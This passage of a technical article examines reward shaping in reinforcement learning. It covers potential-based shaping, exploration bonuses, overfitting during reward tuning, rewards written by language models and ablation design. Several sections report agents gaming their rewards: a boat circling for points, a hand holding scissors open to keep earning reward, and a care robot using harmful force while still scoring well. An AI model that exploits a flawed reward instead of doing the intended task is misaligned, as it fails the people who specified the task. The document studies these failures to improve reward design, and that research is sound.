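DeepMind (2020) presents the CoastRunners boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits only if finishing the race is the target task. OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, with no added bonus, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The potential-based shaping theorem compares a shaped reward with an original one, so it cannot be used to tell whether the original was a poor measure of the task. Even if a developer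 had added potential-based shaping to CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

All three agents repeated actions that gained them reward, so a quick check for any list of bonuses is to look for a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started with more reward than it lost. If a reviewer finds such a loop, the bonus needs closer examination, although the rest of the task may still give the agent reason not to repeat the loop. In a large environment, failing to find a loop is only weak evidence that none exists.

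### Why safe shaping can still fail

The theorem is about optimal policies, which training seldom reaches. Shaping can still determine which policy the agent ends up with, because it affects what the agent tries first and where it gets stuck. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering the agent away from useful parts of the environment.

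*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the potentials affect learning in the same way as initial Q-values. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step, a Q-learning agent moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

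Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for each state s. The terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) enter the first learner's updates through the reward and the second's through its initial Q-values, so the two make identical updates if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions in the same way under almost all the usual selection methods, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state does not change which action looks best.

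Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent an initial estimate of every state's value. More experience will correct a wrong estimate, but this may take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time to find it can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the initial Q-values are too low. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because untried actions keep their high values until the agent tries them.

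A shaping potential can also contain the whole solution. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable expected return from each state as its potential. The expected shaped reward is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. The theorem still holds, but a developer who can supply such potentials has already solved the task. A proof that shaping preserved the optimal policies is therefore not evidence that the agent learned with little help.

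Even with perfect potentials, an agent may learn slowly if its initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko tested such potentials on a 25 × 25 grid in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner. The agent learned quickly with initial Q-values of 0, but with values of 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the values were too high, the agent had to try every action, perhaps several times, before it could recognise the good ones, and when they were too low, the first poor action it tried looked better than any untested one.

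They then tested what happens when the developer adds the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state. The theorem still holds and those states keep their ranking, but the size of the shaping rewards changes. In a grid task with a reward only at the goal, they tried several of these shifts with several initial Q-values. The agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial Q-value.

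The effect also appeared with DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shaping sped up learning when the potentials were unchanged or raised, but lowering them kept performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent reliably solved the task with only two of the tested shifts. These are small tasks with ten training runs per setting, but the differences were large, even though the theorem's guarantee applies equally to all the settings.

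Setting terminal potentials to zero, as the theorem requires, can also cause problems. In a version of the grid task that penalized the agent 1 point per step, the recommended shift made the potentials strongly negative. The agent then received a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, even if it had run out of time. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. It would have recovered with unlimited training.

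Discounting can turn a reward for progress into a penalty. If γ is 0.99 and the current potential is 100, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 1.01 in one step to get a positive shaping reward, and a smaller improvement gives a negative one. This doesn't change the optimal policies, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid small steps in the right direction.

### Bonuses for exploring

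Many developers reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, an approach known as *intrinsic motivation*. This requires less knowledge of the task than designing a potential, because the developer does not have to identify promising states. But the bonus depends on where the agent has been, so the original theorem does not apply. The bonus can also distract the agent from its task. In one known problem, an agent rewarded for observations it fails to predict stays in front of a screen showing random images.

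Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to these exploration bonuses. In their first method, the agent receives the bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm subtracts all of them, adjusted for discounting, so that they add up to zero over the episode. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. Both methods preserve the optimal policies as long as the bonuses do not depend on the agent's future actions. A normalised variant also subtracts the average bonus at every step to avoid one very large penalty at the last step.

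The test environment was DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The exploration bonus was a small amount divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode. The agent could delay finishing and collect more of the bonus by turning left and right on the spot. The results below come from the setting with the largest bonus relative to the value of finishing quickly.

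| Treatment of the bonus | Steps per episode after training | Training steps until convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 635 | Did not converge |
| Ordinary bonus | 62 | 6.1 million |
| Subtracted at the end | 635 | Did not converge |
| Subtracted at the end, normalised | 51 | 1.3 million |
| Subtracted after 10 steps | 38 | 1.2 million |
| Subtracted after 1 step | 36 | 5.9 million |
| Subtracted after 1 step, normalised | 38 | 1.7 million |

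The ordinary bonus taught the agent to reach the goal but also to waste time on the way. Most of the corrected bonuses removed some or nearly all of that waste, but one left the agent no better off than with no bonus, although it has the same guarantee as the others. Forbes and colleagues had expected this risk because a large penalty at the end of an episode can teach the agent that the later parts are bad, when it needs to explore them. They measured variation across 16 parallel environments and do not report repeated training runs with different seeds, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

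In another task, Cliff Walking, the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. Forbes and colleagues used it to test whether exploration bonuses do harm when they are unnecessary. Without a bonus, the agent found the best route in about 500 episodes. With an ordinary novelty bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and it settled on a worse route. With the normalised corrections, it learned about as fast as it did without a bonus. But when the researchers tested the final policies from ten runs, of the corrected bonuses, only the two with a one-step delay produced the best route every time.

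They also lengthened the cliff to 50 columns, expecting that the agent would need a bonus to find the goal. The agent without a bonus still performed near-optimally, so this experiment could not show that the corrected bonuses help when exploration is difficult.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without some reward for exploring. None of the earlier methods guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy did better than an ordinary novelty bonus without that guarantee. These included both of the group's own earlier methods and one that gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. In removing the agent's incentive to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task, the methods also lost much of the bonus's benefit.

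The new method, ADOPS, interferes less because it adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best according to the original reward, and then only enough to prevent that. Unlike potentials, it allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does. ADOPS outperformed the ordinary bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The proof of its guarantee uses the true values of actions, but during training the algorithm has only a neural network's estimates. A wrong estimate could lead it to adjust the wrong bonus.

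### Potentials that change during training

Recent methods often learn the potential instead of having a developer write it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of how good a state is as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds potentials with a model that interprets images, and keeps improving them during training. It relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who extended the theorem to potentials that change over time.

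*Length Value Model* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The two positions are compatible, since the 2012 result still requires the terms to cancel. The agent must gain and give up the same potential when it enters and leaves a state. In the three-state example, if an update lowers the potential of B from 0.5 to 0.3 while the agent is there, the agent has received 0.45 for entering but loses only 0.3 for leaving, so it has a net gain from the round trip. Algorithms that store old experiences and learn from them later can mix rewards from different versions of the potential.

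*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of changing rewards, notes that guarantees proved for tables of values do not automatically extend to neural networks trained on stored experience. A developer who cites the theorem for such a system should at least say when the potential changes, whether stored rewards change with it, and what the code does at the end of an episode.

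Some papers on language models acknowledge that their shaped rewards lack a formal guarantee. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards intermediate steps with a difference of potentials. But it applies that reward to whole groups of attempts and only approximates the value of each state, so it describes the shaping theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the complete system. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses potentials as a model of good feedback, and claims no formal guarantee because the true values are unknown. Without a guarantee, researchers need to score the trained policy by the original measure of success to find out whether shaping led the agent away from the intended task.

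## Tuning a reward without fitting it to one learner

Most developers tune a shaped reward by trial and error rather than deriving it from a theorem. They write a first version, train an agent, watch what it does, change some of the numbers and train again until the behaviour looks right. A developer working on the river task might start with a bonus of 10 for each new position, see the swimmer stall halfway, raise the bonus to 50 and train again.

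Tuning a reward is a search over candidate rewards, and the one that scores best may simply be lucky. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good rewards, each with a true success rate of 50%, and chance shifts each measured rate by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest measured rate will typically be nearly 70%. Retraining with new seeds exposes this kind of luck, but it does not show whether a reward is better only for the *learner* used in the search, meaning one algorithm with one group of settings.

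In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call this second problem overfitting. A reward is overfit if some other reward does worse with the learner used in the search but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. For example, they suspect that large rewards could keep an agent from settling on a policy if its learning rate (how much each update changes its estimates) is high.

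They also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged rewards by watching the agent after training, and 15 had plotted a performance measure. Six had plotted the return from the reward they were changing, which can rise just because the developer has made the reward more generous. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled at a poor level, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

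### The same rewards with different learners

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Success is measured as the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

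They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' success during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. In a second experiment, they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards. Apart from ties, the agreement between two rankings is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

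| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other four pairs, which include DDQN, a variant of DQN | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

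An agreement of 0.07 means that only about 54% of pairs kept their order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But part of this disagreement has other causes. The discount is part of the definition of return, so changing it can change which behaviour a reward favours. Each ranking is also based on only ten training runs per reward, and noise lowers the agreement. The comparison of algorithms avoids the discount problem, but only the agreement between PPO and A2C differs reliably from zero.

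The most extreme cases are better evidence, because Booth and colleagues repeated them. They counted the steps without hunger over all of training. One reward led to about 12,600 such steps with a discount of 0.99 and about 94,300 with a discount of 0.8, averaged over 1,000 new runs each. Another reward had originally led to 232,055 steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference persisted but shrank by almost half, as often happens when researchers retest the largest of many differences.

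For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the success measure itself, without any shaping.

### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, work on Hungry Thirsty for an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the success measure alone, but 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried about four rewards each.

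Of the 30 final rewards, 25 favoured the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still did so when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) favoured the wrong behaviour. The researchers calculated the best policy for each reward, so poor learning cannot explain the result.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000. But 68% may overstate the problem, because a single better result with any of the three algorithms counted as overfitting, and the researchers tested every reward with standard settings instead of the participant's own.

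The invalid rewards arose mainly because participants judged each state by itself. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This participant set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both.

This is a plausible ranking of situations, but the agent maximises a total. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it can collect 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Suppose the food is nine steps away, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back hungry and thirsty. Ignoring the discount, the trip earns roughly

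9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

Drinking for the same 28 steps would earn 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, so the agent does better by never eating. If the food is only three steps away, the trip earns 7.9, while drinking for the same 16 steps earns 4.8. A developer who tests only this easier layout would not notice the mistake.

About 83% of participants judged states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. Designers can safely put a judgement about how good a state is into a potential function instead.

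### When the tuned reward decides the comparison

An overfit reward can make one algorithm look better than another. Suppose a team tunes a reward for its new algorithm, A, and then trains an older algorithm, B, with the same reward. These invented figures are success rates on the target task:

| Algorithm | Reward tuned for A | Reward tuned for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 78% |

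The team sees only the first column and reports that A is 20 points better. With the reward tuned for B, B is 23 points better. Even though both algorithms get the same reward, the comparison favors the one the reward was tuned for. If the reward is tuned separately for each algorithm, with the same number of attempts, the difference is 2 points, which could easily be chance.

The same problem affects ablations. Booth and colleagues point out that if a developer tuned the reward for a learner with a particular component, removing that component may lower performance only because the reward no longer fits the learner.

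Some rewards carry over to other learners. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a search that used the algorithm TD3 to find an additional reward and additional observations. The researchers then gave the reward and observations to two other algorithms, PPO and SAC, without repeating the search, and both improved. A few more training runs can test whether a reward suits other learners.

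### Checking a reward without training an agent

A trained agent's behaviour depends on both the reward and the learner. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to test the reward alone. A person ranks several *trajectories*, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish. The reward ranks the same trajectories by their return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

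coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

In their example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. Adding safe driving and certain crashes to the ranking gives six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

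Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, because it then shifts every expected return by the same amount. The proof assumes that tasks have no time limit.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. To decide which reward was better, the researchers trained three algorithms, each with 18 combinations of settings, and averaged the results. This made it less likely that one favourable learner would determine the answer.

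*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tuned the weights without training an agent. All of them could see the returns their weights gave 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the alignment coefficient. Agents later trained with the rewards from those six participants landed on the pad in 63% of episodes, compared with 20% for agents trained with those from the other five.

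The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The second group's average and standard error were both 20%, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. The game's default reward led to success in every test episode.

The coefficient shows whether a reward favours the right behaviour, but not whether an agent will learn from it. A reward given only for success ranks every success above every failure, yet an agent may still learn nothing from it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training agents takes substantial resources, and acknowledges that it aims to produce aligned rewards, not ones that can train policies. A reward can also score highly despite a loophole that appears in none of the ranked trajectories, so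 Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set.

### Rewards written by language models

Many researchers now have a language model do the tuning. In Eureka, for example, the model writes several rewards as programs. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best reward and prompts the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this process for a simulated robot arm pressing a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and PPO trained a policy with each for a million steps. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

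Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, measured how often such rewards fail. They examined rewards that Eureka and a later system, URDP, generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands:

| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The reward does not teach: reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The agent exploits the reward: reward is high but the task is not done | 10.4% | 4.7% |

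In a pot-lifting task, the language model wrote a reward based on the pot's upward speed, which fluctuated so much during contact that learning collapsed. In another task, it rewarded the agent whenever a pair of scissors was open, so the agent held them slightly open to keep collecting the reward. A search can still discard bad generated rewards like these. Whether a reward works may also depend on the learner.

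Measuring how reliable a reward design method is requires repeating the whole search, not just the final training run with several seeds. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports an experiment on a version of DoorKey that combined five generated rewards with five training seeds. About 96% of the variation in success came from which reward the language model had written, although the uncertainty range was wide, from 66% to 100%.

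For each task, *MLREF* (2026) ran three complete searches, kept the best reward and trained new policies from scratch with five seeds. This retraining guards against one lucky run. But the result is for the best of three searches, and because the final training again used PPO, it does not show how the reward would work with another algorithm.

Researchers also need an ablation to tell which part of a reward-design method produced a gain. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, agents solved the DoorKey task in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward using feedback from training. The researchers then gave the model, before its first attempt, the same advice about typical mistakes that it had received when revising. With this advice given upfront, none of the six comparisons, covering three language models on two tasks, showed a statistically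 reliable benefit from the feedback.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices under matched conditions, and only four clearly helped. These included ranking rewards by success on the task and summarising the feedback for the language model. The researchers also built two methods after trying 24 configurations on four tasks. These ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and they kept those ranks when the researchers excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

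Testing an agent on new tasks cannot reveal a fault in the success measure if those tasks use the same measure. In simulated walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark score, but two of the researchers rated the policies and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, which shows that the benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour whatever the raters think. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

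### Fixing, logging and confirming

Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an algorithm setting that helps the agent learn. The first definition is the success measure, and the developer should fix it before tuning starts. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to redefine success as whatever the agent has learned to do. Before fixing the measure, the developer would do well to test it with a few scripts designed to score well without doing the task.

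The developer should log every reward tried during tuning, including failed ones, along with the learner, seeds, environments, result and reason for the next change. Readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how much of the best score may be due to luck. If the aim is to compare algorithms, each should get the same tuning budget, and the report should also include each algorithm's score with the reward tuned for the other.

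Once the developer has chosen a reward, they should keep it fixed and test it in new training runs with new seeds, at least one different algorithm, and a few different discounts and learning rates. Training with the success measure alone provides a baseline, which in Hungry Thirsty would have beaten most of the experts' rewards for PPO and A2C. If the chosen reward works only with the original learner, the policy may still be good, but the developer has to name that learner in any claim about the reward.

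The last check is to test the reward in environments that played no part in tuning. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports such a test, with the main comparisons registered in advance. Agents trained on a new task with a reward found by automated search solved it with 4 of 20 seeds, while agents trained with three generic alternatives never did. This supports the claim that the reward transfers to some extent. But agents whose reward included information about which events mattered in the new task solved it with all 20 seeds, so the search had not replaced knowledge of the task.

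Learning algorithms tuned on one task also need to be tested on others. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the learning algorithm. It tests four of the resulting programs, each developed on one task, on eight other tasks. The best two beat the baseline on seven of the eight, and the worst beat it on only two. One likely reason is that some programs contained fixed constants, which may not suit a task with larger or smaller rewards.

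## Removing the changes one by one and together

A tuned reward is often one of several changes behind a successful result. The developer may also have ended hopeless episodes early, varied the starting positions and simplified the actions. To find out which changes the agent needed, a researcher has to run ablations, retraining it from scratch with changes removed.

### Keeping the comparison fair

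The researcher should score every version by the target task's measure, because removing a bonus lowers the training return even if the agent behaves the same way.

Every version also needs the same amount of training. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring this in steps instead of episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. This matters a lot when the change under study is early termination, because an agent trained without it has longer episodes and so gets more practice in the same number of episodes than one trained with it.

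Equal tuning is harder to achieve. Developers usually choose the learning rate and other settings with all the changes in place, and those settings may not suit the version with one change removed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) tried three learning rates for one network before comparing several networks on a small grid task. Average success during training was 0.62 with the best rate and 0.12 with the worst. An ablation run at the worst rate would have shown a large drop in success unrelated to the missing component. Patterson and colleagues' minimum standard is to try the same number of settings for every version. As with tuned rewards, the final scores should then come from new seeds.

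Some of the changes worth removing are ones that people don't usually think of as changes. In the university lecture *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) gives an example involving PPO, which is known for "clipping", a limit on how far each update can move the policy. In an experiment with a simulated humanoid, PPO did far better without clipping than without a handful of minor coding choices, including rescaling the rewards.

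An ablation run also has to finish before it can show what a component contributes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, describes one reward signal as apparently essential, but the run without it ran out of memory before producing a clean result, so it can't be counted as a low score.

### Retraining without a change, or only switching it off

Retraining shows whether an agent could have learned without the change. Keeping the trained policy and removing the change only during the test takes much less compute, but it shows only whether that policy relies on the change.

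Suppose the swimmer trains with a display of its exact position. If the tester covers the display, the swimmer may struggle because it has never had to manage without one. A swimmer trained without the display might have learned to watch the riverbank and done just as well. By contrast, removing a shaped reward after training may not hurt performance, because the finished policy no longer needs it, but an agent trained without that reward may never have learned anything.

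| Switched off for the test | Retrained without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds up | Score holds up | The change made little difference while the others were in place |
| Score holds up | Score collapses | The agent needed the change to learn, but the finished policy does not depend on it |
| Score collapses | Score holds up | This policy relies on the change, but another agent can learn the task without it |
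| Score collapses | Score collapses | The agent needed the change to learn, and the policy still needs it |

### Ablations on three simulated robots

Park and colleagues proposed definitions that keep training and testing separate. A *reference environment* is a set of examples of the target task that the developer may study while designing the changes. A *shaped environment* is the developer's modified version of the reference environment, used for training. A *test environment* is a separate set of unshaped examples used to score the trained policy.

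These definitions lead to two nested searches. In the inner one, training optimizes the policy for return in the shaped environment. In the outer one, the developer looks for the shaping whose trained policy scores highest in the test environment, so shaping that makes training easy but teaches behavior that doesn't help with the task is no use. A developer who checks the test scores in every round gradually fits the shaping to the test examples, so a fair final score would need examples that the developer has not used to choose the shaping.

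Park and colleagues applied the idea to three robots from IsaacGymEnvs, a popular suite of simulated tasks. One of them, Anymal, is a four-legged robot that follows movement commands. They started with all the usual human-designed shaping and replaced one element at a time with a plain version. The plain action was a raw motor torque, the plain observation was the simulator's entire state, and the plain episode ending was a time limit. They retrained the agent after each replacement and scored every policy in a fully unshaped environment.

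| Version used for training | Hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shaping | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor torques | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | Not listed | −2,516 |

The scores are only comparable within a column. The humanoid lost less than a third of its score without the shaped reward but nearly all of it with raw torques or raw observations, although most research on automating this work concentrates on rewards. Its shaped actions were already torques, only rescaled, so the seemingly minor change of removing the rescaling cut the score from 7,554 to 67.

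The hand scored nothing without early termination, which normally ends the episode when the object falls. Without it, an untrained hand presumably spends most of its practice time without the object. The hand also scored nothing when every episode began in the same state.

Training on a single goal raised the hand's score to 141,155, more than three times the score with all the shaping. Park and colleagues do not explain this. The most likely reason is that the unshaped test has only one goal, so an agent trained on that goal alone practices only what is tested, while the others divide their training among many goals. If so, the agent is better at a narrower task, and its score is not evidence that it can turn an object to any position on request. But Anymal should then have improved too, and its score got much worse with a single goal, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

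Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training on all three tasks, but their figures for Anymal, −45 with it and −43 without, do not support this. They report neither the number of seeds nor any measure of uncertainty, so small differences in the table may be noise, though the drops to zero are harder to explain that way.

The losses in the table can't be read as each change's share of the credit, because the hand's five losses add up to about 170,000, more than four times the score it had to lose.

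### Why single removals mislead

Two invented examples show how this happens. Each involves a shaped reward and starting positions near the goal, and gives the success rate on the target task after training. In the first example, either change is enough to get learning started:

| | Ordinary starts | Starts near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5% | 80% |
| Shaped reward | 80% | 82% |

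Removing either change alone from the full package lowers the success rate from 82% to 80%, but removing both lowers it to 5%. A researcher who only removed one change at a time would therefore see both as almost useless.

In the second example, the agent needs both:

| | Ordinary starts | Starts near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5% | 5% |
| Shaped reward | 5% | 82% |

Here, removing either the shaped reward or the starting positions lowers the score by 77 points, so researchers might credit each with the whole gain. Park and colleagues' results for the hand look like this, since each of three removals reduced the score to zero.

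In Reveron-Fonseca's study, a real case similar to the first example, an agent had to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps. It saw only part of the grid at a time, and the reward shrank with every step. A network with memory beat a smaller one without memory by 25 percentage points, which looked like clear evidence that remembering helped. But when the researcher gave the smaller network the current step number, it came within about 5 points of the network with memory, which had mostly been using its memory to keep track of time. If the environment had provided the step number from the beginning, removing the memory would have made little difference.

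Even when removing any one change lowers performance, the results may not show which change matters most. *YouRA* (2026) reports that removing any one of an AI research system's four components lowered its score by a statistically significant amount. None of the differences between these losses was significant, however, so the data gave no reliable ranking of the components.

### Testing the combinations

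A *factorial design* avoids these mistakes by training a version for every combination of changes. With two changes there are four versions, as in the tables above, and the *interaction* between the changes is

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

If each change adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, the interaction is zero. In the first example it is 82 − 80 − 80 + 5 = −73, because either change alone produces almost all of the gain. In the second it is 82 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 77, because the changes produce a gain only when both are present.

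The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure performance. If success is 10% with neither change and 70% with either one alone, adding the second change cannot raise success by another 60 points, because success cannot exceed 100%. The interaction is therefore at most −30 points, even if the changes help in unrelated ways. For this reason, it is wise to report all four scores along with the interaction.

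Testing every combination of changes means that each additional change doubles the number of versions to train. The hand had six kinds of shaping, which makes 64 combinations. With ten seeds each, that is 640 training runs, compared with 70 for the full package and six versions that each remove one kind of shaping. Testing every combination is infeasible for a system as expensive to train as OpenAI Five.

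Noise also increases the number of runs needed. An interaction estimate combines four uncertain averages, whereas a single removal compares two, so measuring an interaction with the same precision takes twice as many runs per version and four times as many in total. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which is about how to pay contributors to an open AI challenge, estimates that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs for one pair of changes. An actual test with ten seeds per version failed to confirm an interaction that the experimenters had predicted.

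Some designs test interactions between changes without training a version for every combination. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes a design that tests all eight combinations of three components but adds a fourth only to the best and most informative of them. It also tests the full system with each component removed in turn. For a long list of changes, a researcher could train four kinds of version: the full package, the package minus each change, the unshaped task, and the unshaped task plus each change. With six changes, that makes 14 versions instead of 64. If removing a change from the package makes no apparent difference but adding it alone helps a great deal, something else in the package can replace it. If adding it alone does nothing but removing it is disastrous, it needs at least one of the others. These results narrow down the pairs worth testing in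 full, although they don't show which other changes are involved.

### Searching for several changes at once

Interactions also make environments harder to design. Park and colleagues tried improving one kind of shaping at a time, switching between the plain and human-designed versions and keeping whichever worked better. On all three robots, this search could get stuck in local optima, which differed from one another in at least two kinds of shaping, and sometimes in four.

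They then tested whether a language model could do the designing. They ran Eureka, the reward-writing system from the previous section, with GPT-4 for five rounds of 16 candidates on Anymal. They kept the human-made version of anything the model was not asked to design. A score of 1 means the robot follows its commands perfectly.

| Designed by the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all human design) | 0.973 |
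| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

The model wrote its reward for an environment in which people had already chosen good observations and actions, so the reward result alone does not show that it matched human experts at setting up the whole task. When it had to choose the observations as well, the score fell to 0.196. One plausible reason is that a good reward scores badly when the observations are poor, so the search gets little guidance about what to keep.

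Park and colleagues report only one score per row and no repeated searches, which is weak evidence. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that such searches vary a lot and that the average candidate fails, so they recommend running the search several times.

A newer system has made joint design work on some tasks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) used a language model to evolve observations and rewards together over 30 candidates. They compared this with evolving only the observations, only the reward, or neither, all with the same search budget, and retrained the best candidate from each with ten seeds. Joint design reached 99%, 99% and 85% success on three grid tasks, and 45% and 48% on two robot tasks. Evolving only the reward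 reached 19% and 1% on the two harder grid tasks. Evolving only the observations reached 0% on a task in which a robot arm follows a moving target.

On that arm task, however, redesigning only the reward led to 70% success. Redesigning the observations as well lowered this to 45%, perhaps because the model produced needlessly complicated ones. The researchers could detect this drop only because they had also trained a version with just the new reward.

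The search was also unreliable on the hardest grid task. Of five runs, two produced designs with 76% and 69% success, and the other three stalled below 10%. The main results come from the 76% run. The evolved observations also rely on the simulator's internal state, which a physical robot may not be able to measure. Because the agent still uses these observations during the test, they can be a task restriction.

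### Should benchmarks come without shaping?

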